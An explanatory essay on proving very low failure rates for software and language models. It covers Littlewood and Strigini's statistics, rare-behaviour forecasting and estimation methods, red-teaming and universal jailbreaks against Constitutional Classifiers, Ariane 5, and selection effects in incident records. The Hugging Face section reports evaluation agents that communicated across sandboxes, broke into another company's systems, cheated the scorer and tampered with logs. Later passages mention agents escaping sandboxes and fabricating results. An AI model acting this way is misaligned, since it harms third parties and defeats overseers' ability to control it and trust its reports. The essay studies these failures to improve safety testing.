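A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per flying hour. This limit is reasonable because, even if one system just meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a standard.

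Suppose a system has run for t₀ hours without failing, and failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ. If the tester starts out treating every rate as equally plausible, the clean record turns that belief into the density t₀e^(−λt₀). Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours, e^(−λt), over this density gives

P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

which is one half when t equals t₀. To have an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, the tester must therefore first observe a billion failure-free hours. That is about 114,000 years on one computer, or 114 years on a thousand. The rule of three, which asks for 95% confidence, would triple the time.

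A tester with good reasons to trust the system can start from a more favourable belief, but this is of limited help. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the tester wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, but has time for only a thousand hours of testing. To do so, the tester must already believe before the test that the chance is about 46%. A good development method can't easily justify such a strong belief. If a method has succeeded in all of n projects, and we began with no idea how often it works, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the next still has a one in twelve chance of failure.

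Using redundant versions doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that testers can't assume the versions fail independently, so they would have to measure how often the versions fail together, which takes as much testing as measuring the whole system.

Fixing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, though the one data set in the paper shows a milder slowdown than Christiano's example, in which each failure takes twice as long to find as the last. Engineers testing a command and control system needed about 12 times as long to reach the 130th failure as the 40th, and the estimated time between failures rose 3.7-fold. But in data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which for a safety-critical system might be worse than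 the old one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reviewed the earlier paper 18 years later, in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, and still thought its basic message valid. Cheap computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but those tests are useful only if the simulation is realistic and the program that judges the results can be trusted. The same is probably true of tests on language models, which developers can run millions of times. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected a common reading of the earlier paper, that nobody can ever justify claiming a failure rate below about one in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it.

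### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A language model's answers vary at random, so a query that gets a safe answer today might get a harmful one once in 10,000 attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. An ordinary test records only whether the one answer it sampled was harmful. By measuring the elicitation probability as well, developers can see how close each query came to causing a failure, and use the closest ones to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment:

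1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, by repeated sampling or directly from the model's token probabilities.
2. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of how rare such a query is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back into a probability.

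A straight line means that the exponent of the worst query's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that among 1,000 test queries, the worst has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth worst, which serves as an estimate for the worst of 100, has 10⁻⁸. The exponent halves between 100 queries and 1,000, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst of 10,000 queries, 10⁻¹ for the worst of 100,000, and about one in three for the worst of a million. Yet a developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

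Jones and colleagues tested this on several Claude models, using automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, and the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

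These forecasts were for the probability of one particular harmful text. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale keyword, the average error fell to a factor of about 1.5.

An error of a factor of 50 is tolerable when the alternative is a test that shows nothing. But the method assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as deployment queries, and attackers who adapt to the model will break that assumption. It also assumes that the ten riskiest queries already lie in the part of the tail that follows a straight line. If one query in a million contains a trigger that raises the probability of harm from almost zero to almost one, a line fitted to the other queries won't predict it. The forecasts in the experiments also never extended more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, because checking longer ones would have cost too much.

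*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes a model so that forecasts of its tail risk become more accurate. This might make gradual risks easier to anticipate, but there is no obvious reason it would expose a trigger.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate the probability that an input drawn from the distribution D leads to a catastrophic output, which is how the Alignment Research Center defines risk. They fed random strings, such as English words or fragments of Python code, to three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. As a stand-in for a catastrophe, they used cases where the model's top prediction for the next token was a particular chosen token.

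The researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs to get nearly exact probabilities to compare the estimates against. They kept tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and limited each estimation method to about 65,000 runs so that random sampling would nearly always fail to find the token.

Some of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the failure common, and then weights each failure to correct for the change. If input x has probability p(x) under D and q(x) under q, each failing input counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. For example, if 3,000 samples include 30 failures, and each failing input is 1,000 times more likely under q than under D, the estimated failure rate is 30/3,000 × 1/1,000, or one in 100,000.

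Their main alternative, quadratic logit decomposition, estimates the probability without searching for failing inputs. It records the activations just before the model's output for ordinary inputs, splits each set of activations into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that would produce the chosen token. It is right only if the two parts vary independently, and the method gains most when both contribute about equally to the output.

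Converting Wu and Hilton's average squared errors into typical factors gives the following.

| Method | Typical error, one-layer model | Typical error, four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | factor of 13 | factor of 14 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | factor of 7 | factor of 9 |
| Importance sampling, adjusting each token separately | factor of 4 | factor of 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | factor of 6 | factor of 5 |

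These figures overstate how accurate the methods would be in deployment, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that nobody would know those probabilities in deployment. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated a probability of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no failing input. Such an estimate would be no more useful to a developer than a test record with no failures.

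Parulekar and Liu's own method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. A probability of one in a billion, for instance, could be the product of nine one-in-ten chances, each of which is easy to measure. The method moves through the model's activations, so it doesn't need to construct an input. It was often more accurate than Wu and Hilton's methods when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. Quadratic logit decomposition did better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, because it tends to overestimate, which is the safer error when trying to prevent a catastrophe. The new method also relies on a simplified description of how activations vary, and it sometimes badly underestimated the risk where that description was wrong. Parulekar and Liu tested it on the same three tiny models.

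Estimating a failure's probability without finding an example could be very useful for triggers that nobody can construct. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces one particular hash is infeasible, but treating the hash as random gives an estimate of its probability. They also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a catastrophe. This amounts to ordinary adversarial training if the estimate comes from importance sampling, which relies on failing inputs. Using a method that needs no failing inputs would be something new, perhaps a practical relative of relaxed adversarial training. So far, though, the methods that search for failing inputs have mostly been more accurate than the one that doesn't.

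Newer work applies importance sampling to larger models and whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of a model and reweights them to estimate how often the safe version would give a harmful answer to the same prompt. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and devotes more of the sampling to partial answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event. The "ensemble" here is a set of partial answers, not of models. Both methods are more efficient than plain sampling, but they don't help a developer who hasn't thought of the dangerous prompt.

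### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has deployed a safeguard for language models that it developed through repeated red-teaming. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the safeguard as two programs, one that checks the user's request and one that checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

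Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. None found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most of a set of forbidden questions. But this version refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic revised it. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, the revised classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They increased the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

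The clean result from 3,000 hours of testing and the low refusal rate therefore belong to different systems. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration of the revised system. Over about 3,700 hours, four of the 339 participants passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier system's clean result did not carry over to the revised system, which refused less.

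*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares a version of this two-classifier system with three later designs. The one intended for production first screens each exchange with a linear probe on the model's activations, then passes suspicious exchanges to an ensemble of a probe and a separate classifier. Combining the two looks sensible, since the probe works from activations and the classifier from text. This design used about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that checks every exchange, and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

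Over 1,700 hours and roughly 198,000 queries, red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability, or about 0.005 per thousand queries. This rate excludes queries from users whose refusal rate was 5% or lower, since they may not have been attacking the system, which makes it a fairer measure of how hard it is to find a vulnerability. It doesn't measure how often attacks succeed after someone has found one, because an attacker can reuse it. Similarly, the Go programs had a flaw that went unnoticed for years, but once it was found, they lost nearly every game to opponents who used it.

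### Ariane 5

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in June 1996, carried two computers for measuring its position and motion, one active and one in reserve. Their hardware and software were identical, and much of the software came from Ariane 4. One calculation converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a format that could hold values only up to 32,767. Ariane 4 never produced a value that large early in flight, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity much faster.

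About 37 seconds into the launch sequence, the number became too large for the memory allotted to it. The reserve computer shut down, and the active one shut down less than a tenth of a second later. The main flight computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engines as far as they could turn, and the rocket broke up.

A spare computer protects against a faulty component, because components wear out at different times. Ariane 5's spare computer gave no protection against a software mistake, because both computers received the same input and processed it the same way. This is the extreme case of a common-cause failure, and two copies of one neural network would likewise both fail on any input that made one of them fail. The loss of the rocket was also a failure under distribution shift. The official inquiry found that nobody had tested the computer on a simulated Ariane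 5 trajectory, which would have revealed the fault.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August.

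About 1,200 agents were using an unauthorised message board, despite running in separate sandboxes meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the findings, that the agents developed a universal way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

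Hundreds of copies may have made the same bad decision partly because they share the same weights. The two Ariane 5 computers also failed in the same way, but they did so without influencing each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, so one agent may have found the idea and persuaded the rest. Researchers could test the two explanations by running the same agents on the same task with no way to communicate and counting how many attack.

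Developers would need voting members with different training if shared weights were the main cause, or would need to keep the members apart if it was communication. The sandboxes at OpenAI were supposed to keep them apart. Christiano's 2016 proposal had the agents talk before they voted, which now looks risky.

About 500 agents didn't join the attack, but this is only weak evidence that a unanimity rule, which lets a single objection block an action, would have stopped it. Nobody asked the agents to approve or reject the attack, and those that took no part may have been busy with something else.

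### Evidence before training and release

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Such evaluators could check whether a test is realistic and whether its results are judged reliably. Littlewood and Strigini thought these two doubts would matter most once testing became easy.

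Later that month OpenAI paused training of its latest models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Withholding a model because it failed a test is a good use of testing, but it is harder to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable when a model passes every test. A developer who claims to be "confident" that it is could mean many things. Littlewood and Strigini recommend stating a failure rate together with the degree of confidence in it, and lowering that confidence to account for doubts about the assumptions and the evidence. A developer who did this might have to admit to having little evidence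 about failure rates below one in a million, but everyone would then know where the decision rests on judgement.

### Selection effects in incident records

Records of real incidents are less artificial than tests in some ways, but they include an incident only if somebody notices it, recognises it as a failure and reports it. Suppose a system fails harmfully 10,000 times in a year and its operators notice and record 1% of the failures, or 100 incidents. If the number of failures halves the next year while better monitoring doubles the share that operators notice, they again record 100 incidents, and the records don't show the improvement.

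The Decoder describes a report of 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for example by escaping sandboxes or fabricating results. The incidents show that such behaviour happens, but we can't calculate its rate without knowing how many tasks the agents attempted and how many of those anyone checked.

People investigate only some incidents in depth, and these tend to be large, visible and embarrassing. METR's investigators worked on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI defined which dates counted as part of the incident and redacted some of the report. The investigators state that, except where the report notes otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper investigation should establish, among other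 things, which safeguards were active, whether agents colluded, and whether a particular part of training caused the behaviour. Few ordinary incident reports are likely to establish all of this.

Unanimous voting also introduces a selection effect into deployment records. When an ensemble's members disagree, the system abstains and a person reviews and records the case. If every member makes the same mistake, the system acts without logging a disagreement, and the failure goes unrecorded unless the harm is obvious. A record built from abstentions will therefore consist mostly of cases in which the unanimity rule worked. Developers can correct for this by having people check a random sample of the unanimous decisions, though by the rule of three, the sample's size limits how low a failure rate it can confirm.
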